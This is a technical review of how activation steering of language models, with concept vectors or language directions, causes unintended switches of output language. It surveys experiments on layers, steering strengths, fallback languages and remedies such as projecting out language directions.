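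At α = 200, the top tokens for joy included *happiness*, *ecstatic* and *laughter*, and those for medicine included *cardiovascular* and *clinical*. All the published words are English, but this doesn't establish which languages dominate under strong steering. The list contains only full words selected from the top ten tokens, so it leaves out fragments such as *happ* and could also have omitted a character from another script. The texts used to create the vectors also came from English instructions, which makes English words likely anyway.

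How often the dominant tokens were related to the concept depended on the layer and the sign of α. They were related less often when the team steered early layers. At α = −200, none of the top tokens the team plotted were related to the concept. Steering strongly against a trait may therefore produce words with no obvious connection to it, in whatever language the opposite direction makes more likely.

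Sometimes a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token, and the text turned into punctuation. The concept score can still be high on broken text, because the language model that scored the outputs was instructed to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. With the vector for evil, the scoring model also gave credit for words like *cold* and *sad* until the team wrote a stricter instruction.

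There is very little direct evidence about the language of the output at these strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues increased α until a few tokens dominated, but didn't record which language the output was in. Kialy and colleagues did record it, but only at strengths where the text was still fluent.

### How one foreign word pulls in more

Below the limit, the next token still depends on the model's earlier output, so a single foreign word can change what comes next. In the three-word example at α = 10, *amor* scores 13 and *love* scores 12. Suppose random sampling picks an English word anyway, and its presence in the context adds 2 points to English candidates. The next time the model generates a word for love, *love* scores 14 and beats *amor*, although α hasn't changed. The added points lower the crossing point from α = 13.3 to about 6.7.

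Small probabilities per token also add up over an answer. If a model answering in Spanish has a 1% chance of switching to English at each token, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one switch. If the model then has only a 0.2% chance per token of returning to Spanish, each English stretch would last 500 tokens on average, and only about a sixth of the tokens in a very long text would be Spanish.

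These numbers are invented, but related experiments support the mechanism. When Yoo and colleagues placed a fixed English passage before requests in other languages, the model often answered in English, so they translated the passage as well. That passage was much longer than one stray word, but *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the single-token case. Steering only the first activation of a response to a harmless request into the region typical of refusals made the model refuse, and the activations of the following tokens stayed in that region. The same may hold for regions associated with particular languages.

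A foreign word doesn't always switch the rest of the answer to another language. In the mathematics experiments by Song and colleagues, many of the switches under steering were stray sentences in otherwise Vietnamese answers, so the model did return to Vietnamese. A name in Latin letters usually has no lasting effect on a Chinese text either. Whether the model returns to the original language probably depends on how much text in that language precedes the foreign word, and on whether the vector is still applied at every later token.

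A researcher could measure this feedback by inserting one English word into a half-finished Spanish answer and comparing the probability of further English at several values of α. Replacing the first foreign token with its Spanish equivalent and letting the model continue would show how many switches depend on that token.

### Fragments, bytes and mixed scripts

Strong steering acts on tokens, and many tokens aren't whole words. A fragment like *happ* needs a particular continuation. If the vector raises the score of a Chinese character or a Cyrillic syllable at the next step, the model may attach it to the Latin fragment and produce a word in two scripts.

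*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which describes a method for deliberately steering language, includes garbled output in its troubleshooting guide. One illustration of failed Spanish steering reads "Neil Arm— Arm Arm ## fue fue fue", and the Hindi one breaks into fragments of different scripts. According to the guide, the first one to five tokens can be nonsense even when the total probability of target-language tokens is high. The causes it lists are too large a push, a vector added at the wrong place, and poor-quality features, so garbled text alone doesn't prove that α was too high.

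Single-byte tokens are even more fragile. A Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8. The first byte gives the length, and the next two must be continuation bytes from a restricted range. If a model at the limit draws continuation bytes with a probability of 10% at each step, it completes a character it has begun only 1% of the time and otherwise produces invalid text. This estimate follows from the encoding and the proposition, not from measurements of steered text.

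The layer a vector comes from may affect how mixed the tokens are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) multiplied language-specific SAE features by the unembedding matrix. Features from deep layers mostly promoted tokens of their own language, while those from shallow layers tended to promote generic tokens, often English or from several languages. The limit LN(v) Wᵀ uses the same kind of product, so an extreme push along a shallow "German" feature might produce English or mixed fragments. This difference between layers would also explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found fewer concept words when they steered early layers.

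### Code: a way of writing or loose tokens

When a steered model produces code while writing a recipe, there are two possible causes. The vector may have put the model into a state in which it writes programs, in which case the output should have matching brackets and recurring variable names. Or the vector may only raise the scores of tokens that are common in code, such as a curly bracket or a line break followed by spaces, which then appear without any structure. At the limit of very strong steering, only the second is possible, because the model no longer takes account of earlier tokens, which it must do to close a bracket it opened.

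The coding vector of Taimeskhanov and colleagues did neither, as far as their list shows. Its top words at α = 200 included *robot*, *widget*, *digital* and *software*. The team had asked for first-person sentences that express the concept, so the positive texts were probably prose about coding rather than programs. But the list would have left out brackets and indentation, because they aren't full words.

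An older experiment did find a state in which a model writes code. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a layer 8 vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary questions in Python. He then searched for more vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16 but were at right angles to all the earlier ones. About 800 of them made the model write code, mostly Python and occasionally something like JavaScript. The outputs contained class definitions with methods, not just scattered symbols. One had a Chinese word meaning "qualified" in the middle of a class name.

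The vectors were orthogonal at layer 8, but a reader who repeated the measurement found that most of them led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors didn't. A concept vector orthogonal to a known code direction could therefore still trigger code, and a cosine check at the steered layer would miss it. That doesn't mean this is likely to happen by accident, since the search was designed to find such vectors. The additional vectors also had to be about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and had no effect when scaled down to 7.

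In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for five language or library pairs, including Python and C++, and tested them on CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt named no programming language, the unsteered models nearly always wrote Python. Steering could change which language or library the models used, often even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. Steering toward common targets such as Python and NumPy was generally easier than steering toward rare ones.

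The team also raised α from 1 to 4.5 in CodeGemma, using a vector for choosing between two plotting libraries. The target library appeared more and more often, but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete. Prose degrades in a similar way, and the preference for common targets fits the idea that a model that switches to a programming language is most likely to switch to Python. But every prompt in this study asked for code, so it can't show how often steering would turn a recipe into a program.

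Some of the code in steered samples would have appeared without steering, so someone who saw only those samples might wrongly attribute it to the steering vector. Andrylie and colleagues let Llama-3.2-1B write without a prompt. In their printed example, the unsteered model began with an English request for a Python snippet. With the same random seed and features for Spanish, Russian or Chinese, the text again began as an English request for Python and then changed language. With German features, the model wrote a Python condition that printed a German sentence.

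None of these experiments steered a prose answer with an unrelated concept and counted how often code appeared. The evidence that ordinary concept vectors cause code-like output is so far limited to the shared vocabulary, the existence of directions that produce code, and scattered examples.

### No single breaking point

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the steering strength at which text breaks down. They built difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics and tested them on two chat models. A larger language model labelled each output as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted (nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols). Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 outputs.

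For each choice of steered positions, they recorded the lowest α at which most outputs began to break down:

| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | 3 | 3 |
| Whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Output only | 50 | 80 |

With the same kind of vector, steering only the last token of the prompt instead of the whole prompt raises the α at which the output breaks down by a factor of about 17 in Gemma and 27 in Llama. An α of 10 would ruin the output if applied to the whole prompt, but might do little if applied only to the last token.

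Part of the reason may be that later tokens can still attend to an intact prompt when the engineer steers little of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a vector added at the output positions also directly affects the token scores. These values are rough because Gao and colleagues chose them as upper limits for their experiments.

These thresholds also mark breakdown rather than language switching. None of the three labels covers answers in the wrong language, so a fluent English answer to a Spanish question could count as normal. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, which would hide a switch in the second or third sentence. As α rose, the share of outputs that expressed the concept first grew and then fell, while corruption increased steadily. Language switching could begin at any point along these curves.

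The breaking point also varies from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues compared the steering vector with each prompt's ideal direction, which leads from the prompt's normal answer to a good answer expressing the concept. The part of the vector at a right angle to that direction made both the concept appear and the text break down at lower strengths. Prompts with similar ideal directions did not tend to respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, each token's peak likewise falls at a different α in each context.

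Studies that steer language on purpose have the same problem. *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses one method with α = 5 for Llama and α = 100 for Gemma. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, small changes in α turned fluent mixed-language text into repetition.

Even within one model, the same α can have a stronger effect in one language than in another. Yoo and colleagues adjusted α for each language according to the average norm of the residual stream on text in that language. Without this adjustment, Thai answers might switch more often than Spanish ones because the steering vector was larger relative to the Thai activations.

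## Which language the output falls into, and at which layers

A steered answer might change language because the push is strong, whatever its direction, or only because part of the push points along a language direction. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav compared the effects of strength and direction in over 1.26 million generations by two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B with 24 layers and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 16. Direction mattered far more than strength in Qwen, and less clearly so in Llama.

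### Language directions and random directions

To find a language direction, Srivastav recorded each layer's activations on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents and subtracted their overall mean μ. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, supplied 150 candidates per layer. The candidate that best separated the two languages became the language direction d, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation h on this axis is

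z(h) = (h − μ) · d

Steering shifts that position by a multiple of Δ, the average distance between the two languages on the axis:

h′ = h + αΔd

At α = 1, an average English activation moves to the average Chinese position, and at α = 5 it moves five times as far. As a control, Srivastav used random vectors scaled to the same length as the steering push. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's answers for pushes at layer 18 with α = 5.

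| Prompts and target | Unsteered | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, pushed towards Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese prompts, pushed towards English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The bottom row matters more for concept steering, where the usual failure is a switch from the user's language to English. A large random disturbance lowered the share of Chinese characters by only 0.024. If Qwen generated English words internally and translated them in late layers, the disturbance should have left much of the text in English.

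Random vectors are a lenient control, though. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so at α = 5 it moves the activation about a tenth of the distance between English and Chinese, in either direction. A concept vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.2 would cover the whole distance. Random vectors also spread their length evenly over all dimensions, while real text probably varies mainly along a much smaller number, and a concept vector is more likely to lie along those. Vectors for several unrelated topics, built from texts with balanced languages, would be a stricter control.

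In Llama, random vectors caused some drift in the late layers, so a switch after late steering in this model is weaker evidence that the vector contained a language component. Srivastav attributes the drift to the model's smaller size, but the two models also differ in developer, training data and number of layers.

Srivastav also concludes that the language direction changes the form of an answer but not its meaning or whether the model refuses, which the printed samples don't fully support. Llama refused to respond to a harmless Spanish sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes. Steering towards English at layer 5 produced an English refusal, but steering at layer 9 produced a friendly request for more context. Without steering, Qwen correctly answered in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but when steered into English at layer 18, it denied this. Steering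 can therefore change both language and content, whether it uses a language direction or a concept vector.

### The layers at which each change works

The effective layers depended on the model, the language pair and the direction of change. For comparison, the last row of the table comes from *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, in which Chou and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with single SAE features.

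| Model | Change | Most effective layers | Share of the model's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English to Chinese | 17–23 | 71–96% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | 21–29% and 71–88% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish to English | 12–17 | 50–71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 | 25–38% and 69–100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 | 25–63% and 88–100% |
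| Gemma-2-9B | English to Spanish or French | 29–36 | 69–86% |

All three models respond to steering away from English in late layers. Early steering works in Llama and for Spanish in Qwen, but has little effect in Gemma. The Gemma experiments changed only one feature at a time, which may be too little for the early layers.

Qwen strongly resisted steering from English to Chinese at layer 12, the middle of the network. At α = 3, an English prompt still got an English answer when steered at layer 12, but got a Chinese answer when steered at layer 17. Srivastav suggests that the model switches from meaning to language-specific wording around layer 12, so steering there disrupts both. That remains a guess, since Llama shows no such resistance and steering Qwen from Chinese to English works smoothly across the middle layers.

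This asymmetry matters because engineers often add concept vectors near the middle of the model. In Qwen, an English component added at layers 12 to 17 would act where Spanish answers turn into English most easily. An equally large Chinese component at layer 12 would do little to an English answer. Concept steering could therefore cause more switches to English than to Chinese, even if vectors were contaminated with the two languages equally often.

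At the last layer of Qwen, every nonzero α made the output for English prompts almost entirely Chinese, but the text tended to collapse into repetition. The last layer of Llama behaved similarly. Steering at the last layer raises the scores of the same tokens at every step, and no later layer can correct it. The collapse depends on steering strength, however. At α = 0.5 in Qwen's last layer, 98.1% of the characters were Chinese and the repetition rate was 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 at layer 17 with α = 3.

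Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar asymmetry by copying activations between prompts. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one pair of languages and badly in another, such as from Hindi into English and from Kashmiri into Chinese. One layer at a time, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt that the model translates well and used it to replace the corresponding vector in the prompt that it translates badly. To separate the effect of language from that of content, they also tried copying the vector from an unrelated sentence, copying an average over many sentences, and adding the difference between the averages for the two language pairs as a steering vector.

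In Gemma-3-4B, none of these vectors did much before layer 15. At layer 16, all four moved the output into English about equally well. Copying a vector at layer 15 raised a standard score of overlap with the correct English translation by about 8 points, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5, whether the vector came from the same sentence or another one. Which sentence the vector came from mattered only from layer 17 on. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the language pair.

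Copying a vector for a language other than English changed the output language less often than copying one for English, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. The output changed from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. These three pairs ranked in the same order in two other models.

| Model | Switch to English begins | Content begins to transfer | Choice between closely related languages |
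|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer's experiment shows that vectors copied from a prompt requesting English can determine the output language at an earlier layer than vectors copied from a prompt requesting another language. They describe this middle-layer signal as an English default, but the experiment does not show what the model would write if no language were requested. It also replaced vectors only at the last prompt position, so language information at other positions remained in place.

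Their attempt to reproduce the switch with SAE features failed. In Gemma, copying or adding averaged vectors at the critical layer made 76% to 97% of outputs English, while the selected SAE features left the share at its starting level of 0% to 5%, even at four times the normal strength. The 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the English direction at layer 13 but only about half of it at layers 15 and 16, so an engineer who checks a concept vector only for SAE features labelled as English could miss an English component at those two later layers. Comparing the vector with an ordinary difference of means between languages avoids this problem.

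### What happens when the language signal is removed

A concept vector could also weaken whatever keeps the answer in Spanish, so that the model drifts to its fallback language. To find that language, Srivastav removed the component along the language direction from each activation:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

Removing it at early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts at its usual 0.890. Removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 0.176 and shifted the output strongly towards English. In Llama, removal at the last layer reduced the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that both models default to English and need an active signal to keep writing Chinese.

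The formula allows a more cautious interpretation. Removal sets the language coordinate z(h) to zero, its value at the mean μ, rather than erasing it. Srivastav computed μ from equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so zero lies roughly midway between the two languages. For an average Chinese activation, removal is therefore the same as steering halfway to English. On this interpretation, the midpoint decodes as English, so the boundary between the languages lies on the Chinese side of it. This is an inference from the formula, since the study didn't test the midpoint separately.

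The steering results complicate even this interpretation. Steering towards Chinese at the last layer with α = 0.5 also moves an average English activation to the midpoint, and the output was 98.1% Chinese characters. The same midpoint therefore produced English for Chinese prompts and Chinese for English prompts. Activations in chat answers may lie somewhat closer to Chinese than those in United Nations documents, so steering would have moved them past the midpoint, while removal placed them exactly on it. Feedback may also contribute, because each Chinese token makes further Chinese more likely, whereas removal returns every new activation to the midpoint. In either case, the last-layer results alone are weak evidence for an English default.

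Better evidence comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name coloured shapes in German, French and Chinese. They identified 16 attention heads (components that move information between positions) that carry the language of the question into the answer. They then set the output of these heads to zero, which doesn't insert an average of two languages.

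| Change to Qwen3-VL-8B | German questions answered in English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads set to zero | 99.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| The same heads and 64 more that also carry language | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| The 64 additional heads alone | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Setting random heads to zero never produced English. German and French answers therefore need an active signal, without which this model falls back to English. Chinese answers are also supported by the residual stream. From about layer 4 on, the last prompt position already encodes the language of the conversation, and a wider set of heads and late layers can use that information. Replacing it with its English average at layer 8 had no effect alone, but produced English in 89% of Chinese runs when the 16 heads were also off. French had a weaker backup of this kind, and Gandikota and colleagues detected none for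 German.

The answers in this experiment were names of shapes, so they don't show whether a long answer, normally in German, would stay in English. With drawings of everyday objects, zeroing the 16 heads produced English answers in 23.7% of runs across the three languages, compared with 62.7% for the shapes.

This redundancy may also explain why Srivastav could not fully suppress Spanish by removing one direction. Srivastav suggests that language occupies several dimensions, so enough of the signal survives to produce some Spanish. The two studies differ on which languages are hardest to remove, since Chinese mostly disappeared in one but persisted in the other. They used different Qwen models and intervened on different parts, so neither result supports a general rule about Chinese or languages in Latin script.

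The output sometimes falls into a mix of languages rather than clean English. *Translation Heads* (2026) disabled the 1% of attention heads in Gemma-3-12B most responsible for the output language, and translations into French then mixed French with English or other languages. Disabling heads responsible for meaning instead left the text in French but made the translation worse. A steering vector that damages the language heads could therefore produce a mixed answer even if the vector itself contains no English.

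English is also only the first of several fallback languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) gave 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the neurons tied to one major language after another. With the English neurons off, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off as well, the answers that switched language were mainly in Russian and sometimes in Italian, Spanish or Arabic. With Spanish, Italian and Portuguese also off, the model wrote Russian, Arabic and Chinese more often, and switching off more languages led to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Mistral-Nemo fell back on languages in a slightly different order.

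Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted throughout, which suggests that the selected neurons account for only part of each language. The order also matters when interpreting scattered switches. If a concept vector weakens both English and the user's language, the model may answer in Russian even though the vector is unrelated to Russian.

### Basins for each language

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why models tolerate most pushes and then change language abruptly. They argue that the layers pull activations into separate regions, or basins. After a small push, an activation stays in its basin and the following layers correct much of the disturbance. If a push moves it across the boundary, the same correction keeps it in the neighbouring basin.

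To look for such basins, the team took an activation x and a direction u at a right angle to it, and moved along a circle through both:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle from the original activation. Every point on the circle has the same length as x. On a straight line, the vectors would keep getting longer and the layers' contribution would approach a constant, much like the prompt-independent limit under very strong steering.

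The team sent every point on the circle through several layers f and measured how fast the result moved as θ changed:

speed(θ) = ‖ d f(γ(θ)) / dθ ‖

Speed is low in a basin, where the layers bring neighbouring points closer together than elsewhere on the circle, and peaks at a boundary, where they spread neighbouring points apart. On circles through two activations from real text, each activation lay in its own low-speed region, with a peak between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one low-speed region.

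Finlayson and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 over English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. They subtracted the English average from the other two to get directions from English to Chinese and to Greek, and extended the circle to a sphere that covers both directions. They then mapped what layers 16 to 19 did to the sphere around activations from six documents, two in each language. All six maps showed three basins, with the English basin the largest, and each activation lay in the basin of its own language.

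If this holds for other directions, a push that moves a Greek activation out of its basin is more likely to land it in the English basin than in the Chinese one. However, the maps show only a two-dimensional slice for three languages in one model, and a basin that is large in this slice may not be large in the full space.

The circle also helps explain why random pushes had so little effect in Qwen. Adding a vector at a right angle to an activation turns the activation by the arctangent of the vector's length divided by the activation's. A push 40% as long as the activation turns it by about 22 degrees, one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees, and no push turns it by a full 90. Along random directions, the speed peaks at about 90 degrees, so a random push can approach that boundary but never cross it. The boundary towards another language must be closer, since ordinary steering crosses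 it. This explanation is an inference from measurements on different models.

The team checked that the basins correspond to output language by moving English and Chinese activations along the English-to-Chinese direction, with nearly all of the context removed. The most likely next token was English in the basin on the English side and Chinese in the other. Because the distance an activation has to move differs from token to token, a fixed α can leave it in the English basin or carry it past the Chinese one.

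Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose α separately for each activation. Their adaptive method searches along the steering direction for the lowest point of the next basin and sets α so that the activation lands there. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the activation is usually Chinese already, and the method does not change it. In the rare cases without a second basin in either direction, the method uses a fixed α.

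They compared it with three alternatives. The untuned version adds the plain difference between the English and Chinese averages. The tuned version uses the single strength, α, that worked best on 1,000 other activations. The oracle tries many values of α on each test case and keeps the best, so it gives an upper limit on what choosing α can achieve. The tests used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages, and the table shows the most likely next token.

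| How α was chosen | Chinese token, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese token, web pages | Other language, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Most of the gain over the untuned version came from finding a better fixed strength. The adaptive method closed only about 9% of the gap in Chinese tokens between tuned and oracle steering on Wikipedia, but about 41% on other web pages, where the tuned strength was applied to a kind of text it hadn't been tuned on. Basins therefore help in choosing how strongly to steer, but they leave many of the failures unexplained.

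Even the oracle failed at every steering strength when the model was in the middle of an English word, because the rest of the word had to be English. Accidental switches may therefore begin mostly at word boundaries, where several languages are possible. The experiment only tested single next tokens and deliberate steering from English to Chinese. The measurements would need to be repeated with a concept vector to show whether fluent switches, such as those under informal steering in Gemma, begin when an activation crosses into the English basin.

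### Drift without steering

Models also switch out of the expected language without steering, and they switch to similar languages as they do with it. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that retrieve documents and place them in the prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They wrote the question, the instructions and four worked examples in one language and varied only the language of the retrieved passages.

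With Chinese questions from one benchmark, Llama answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the passages were also in Chinese, 79.5% with Russian passages, 77.7% with Arabic ones and 68.4% with English ones. Answers in the wrong language were usually in English, even when the prompt contained only Arabic and Russian, so copying the language of the passages can't fully explain the switching.

The wrong-language answers often had the right content. For Chinese questions with English passages, translating the answers into Chinese raised their overlap score with the reference answers from 0.182 to 0.263. Li and colleagues infer that the models understood the material but failed to stay in the right language while writing, partly because English tokens are so common in training. They also observed that answers often started in the right language and drifted into another during the reasoning.

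Steering and foreign passages might disturb the choice of language in the same way, but the comparison is limited because about 55% to 74% of the drifted answers mainly involved a different spelling or form of a name. Factual questions make this likely because their passages contain many names, while recipes and advice contain few.

The models did not always fall back to English. On a second benchmark, English accounted for only 32.3% of Llama's wrong-language answers when both the question and the passages were Arabic, and for 24.4% of Qwen's in one combination of Arabic and Russian. On a third, it accounted for 45.0% of Qwen's with Arabic throughout. Because these percentages cover only wrong-language answers, some may be based on few cases, but they still show that the prompt can affect which wrong language a model answers in.

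### Do models trained heavily on Chinese fall back to Chinese?

The Qwen models tested so far have mostly fallen into English rather than Chinese, although their developers are Chinese. With its language heads removed, Qwen3-VL-8B answered German and French questions in English. Qwen2.5-7B also drifted mainly to English in the retrieval experiments. But Gandikota and colleagues found traces of Chinese as a second default. Before the late layers put the answer into the language of the question, the word that best matched the model's internal signal for a shape was always English for German questions. For French questions, it was English for 84.2% of the images and Chinese for the rest.

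Unlike these experiments, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) steered with concepts. It used vectors for emotions such as happiness, hostility and desperation in nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. Jeong added the vector at every layer, with its strength set as a fraction of the activation's length. At strengths of 0.03 and above, Qwen2.5-1.5B inserted Chinese words into its output. The effects of adding the vector at successive layers accumulate, so a strength of 0.03 here isn't comparable to 0.03 at a single layer.

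The Chinese words matched the emotions. The desperation vector produced an expression for having searched, the hostility vector produced a word for "invade", and the happiness vector produced a phrase meaning "finally arrived". Jeong concludes that the vectors encode the experience of an emotion rather than its name. A simpler explanation is that steering boosted Chinese words with related meanings more than their English counterparts, as it did with 爱 in the example of the three words for love. Either way, a fallback after a loss of language information would not explain this match.

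The text was also close to breakdown. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, perplexity rose from 40.8 at a strength of 0.005 to 958.8 at 0.05. Llama-3.2-3B broke down as badly, with perplexity rising from 28.7 to 1252.9, but Jeong reports Chinese words only for Qwen. Gemma-3-1B tended to repeat words, and its instruction-tuned version produced emoji when steered towards happiness. The form of the breakdown thus depends on the model, and Qwen plausibly produced Chinese words because its training data contains a large share of Chinese.

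Jeong regards the findings on Chinese as preliminary because they come from one model family and a few emotions. The study doesn't report how often the output switched language or compare the results with random vectors, and Qwen models sometimes insert Chinese characters without any steering. The prompts were in English, so falling back to English could not have been detected as a switch. With Spanish or German prompts, English and Chinese would both count as switches. The share of each would show whether concept steering in Qwen leads to the same fallback language as removing its language heads.

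## Keeping the output language stable while steering

An engineer can protect the output language by changing how the concept vector is built, adjusting the layer and strength, adding a second vector for the wanted language, or changing how the model picks each token. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on steering language itself or on unsteered models.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where the evidence comes from |
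|---|---|---|
| Matched contrasts and averages over languages | Concept vector | Concept steering, without an unmatched vector for comparison |
| SAEs trained on multilingual text | Concept vector | Language steering |
| Projecting out a language direction | Concept vector or activation | Language steering, on activations only |
| Lower steering strength | Size of the push | Concept steering |
| Restoring the activation's size | Activation | Language steering |
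| Counter-vector for the wanted language | Activation | Mostly language steering, sometimes combined with a topic or behaviour vector |
| Optimal control | Activation | Language steering |
| Masking wrong-language tokens | Token scores | Unsteered models |

### Building a cleaner vector

The easiest precaution is to use the same mix of languages in both sets of texts, since any mismatch becomes part of the vector. An engineer can also compute the vector separately in several languages and average the results. Averaging keeps the part that the languages share and partly cancels the language-specific parts, provided these are unrelated to each other. The topic vectors of Schut and colleagues suggest that a language-specific part is about half as long as the shared part. Averaging over five languages would reduce it to 0.5/√5, or about 22% of the shared part's length.

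Averaging steering vectors across languages can't remove a bias towards English that they all share. Kialy and colleagues kept only features that separated slang from literal use in three languages, and their vector still promoted English slang.

For vectors made of SAE features, the SAE's training text also matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal shares of 21 languages, using the same architecture and number of training steps. In Gemma-2-9B, language vectors from the multilingual SAEs produced the intended language more often and gave better translations and summaries. The gains in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller. Training one SAE took about three hours on a single H100 GPU, so training multilingual SAEs for a few layers takes little compute.

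The same study found that the ready-made Llama Scope SAEs distinguish languages less well than the raw activations. A concept feature from such an SAE could easily mix a topic with a language, although the study didn't test concept features.

Steering without SAEs may work better. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of forcing Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a given language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. It scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers. A plain difference of means scored 84.5 on average, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3.

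### Projecting out a language direction

If a finished concept vector v still contains a language component, the engineer can subtract it:

v′ = v − (v · d) d

The language direction d has length 1. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures the sea and the second measures English as opposed to Spanish. If the sea vector is v = (4, 3) and d = (0, 1), then v · d = 3, and removing the language component leaves v′ = (4, 0). At α = 10, v pushes the activation 40 units towards the sea and 30 towards English, while v′ pushes it only the 40 units towards the sea.

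The result depends on a good estimate of d. Suppose the English texts used to find d mentioned the sea more often than the Spanish ones did, giving an estimate of (0.6, 0.8). Then v · d = 4.8 and v′ = (1.12, −0.84). The projection has removed 72% of the sea component and left a push towards Spanish. Estimating d from translations of the same sentences avoids this error because both sides have the same content. If the concept overlaps with English, as informality may, projecting out even a perfect d removes part of the concept.

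Removing one direction may also not be enough. If English and Spanish also differ along a third dimension, and v = (4, 3, 2), then removing the second component leaves (4, 0, 2), which at α = 10 still pushes the activation 20 units towards English along that dimension.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that language features can be redundant. They projected French SAE features out of Gemma 2 2B's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In some layers, removing the top two French features together hurt the prediction of French by far more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A plausible reason is that either feature can partly substitute for the other.

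An engineer can remove several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix D are language directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − D Dᵀ v

The averages of 21 languages span at most 20 dimensions, a small part of an activation that has thousands. But removing those dimensions could also remove something the languages share. In six layers, Deng and colleagues found that the second-strongest French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at Spanish.

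Deng and colleagues changed activations, whereas the formulas above change only the concept vector. This difference matters for a user writing in Spanish. Removing the language direction from the activation also removes the signal that keeps the answer in Spanish. Removing it from the vector leaves that signal in place, because v′ is at a right angle to d:

(h + αv′) · d = h · d

This guarantee holds only at the steered layer. Later layers may still turn the concept into English words, and at high strength even a vector with no language component eventually overrides the prompt's language.

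### Choosing the layer and the strength

An engineer can find a safe strength directly by running the same prompts at α = 0 and at increasing values, and stopping before language retention or fluency falls clearly below the unsteered level. Telling 97% retention from 92% at a 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 320 independent answers at each setting. Because the same α can affect languages differently, the limit should be based on the language that switches first. Limiting α weakens the concept in the output, and some concepts may not appear at all below the limit. Choosing α separately for each activation, as in the work on basins, could reduce this problem.

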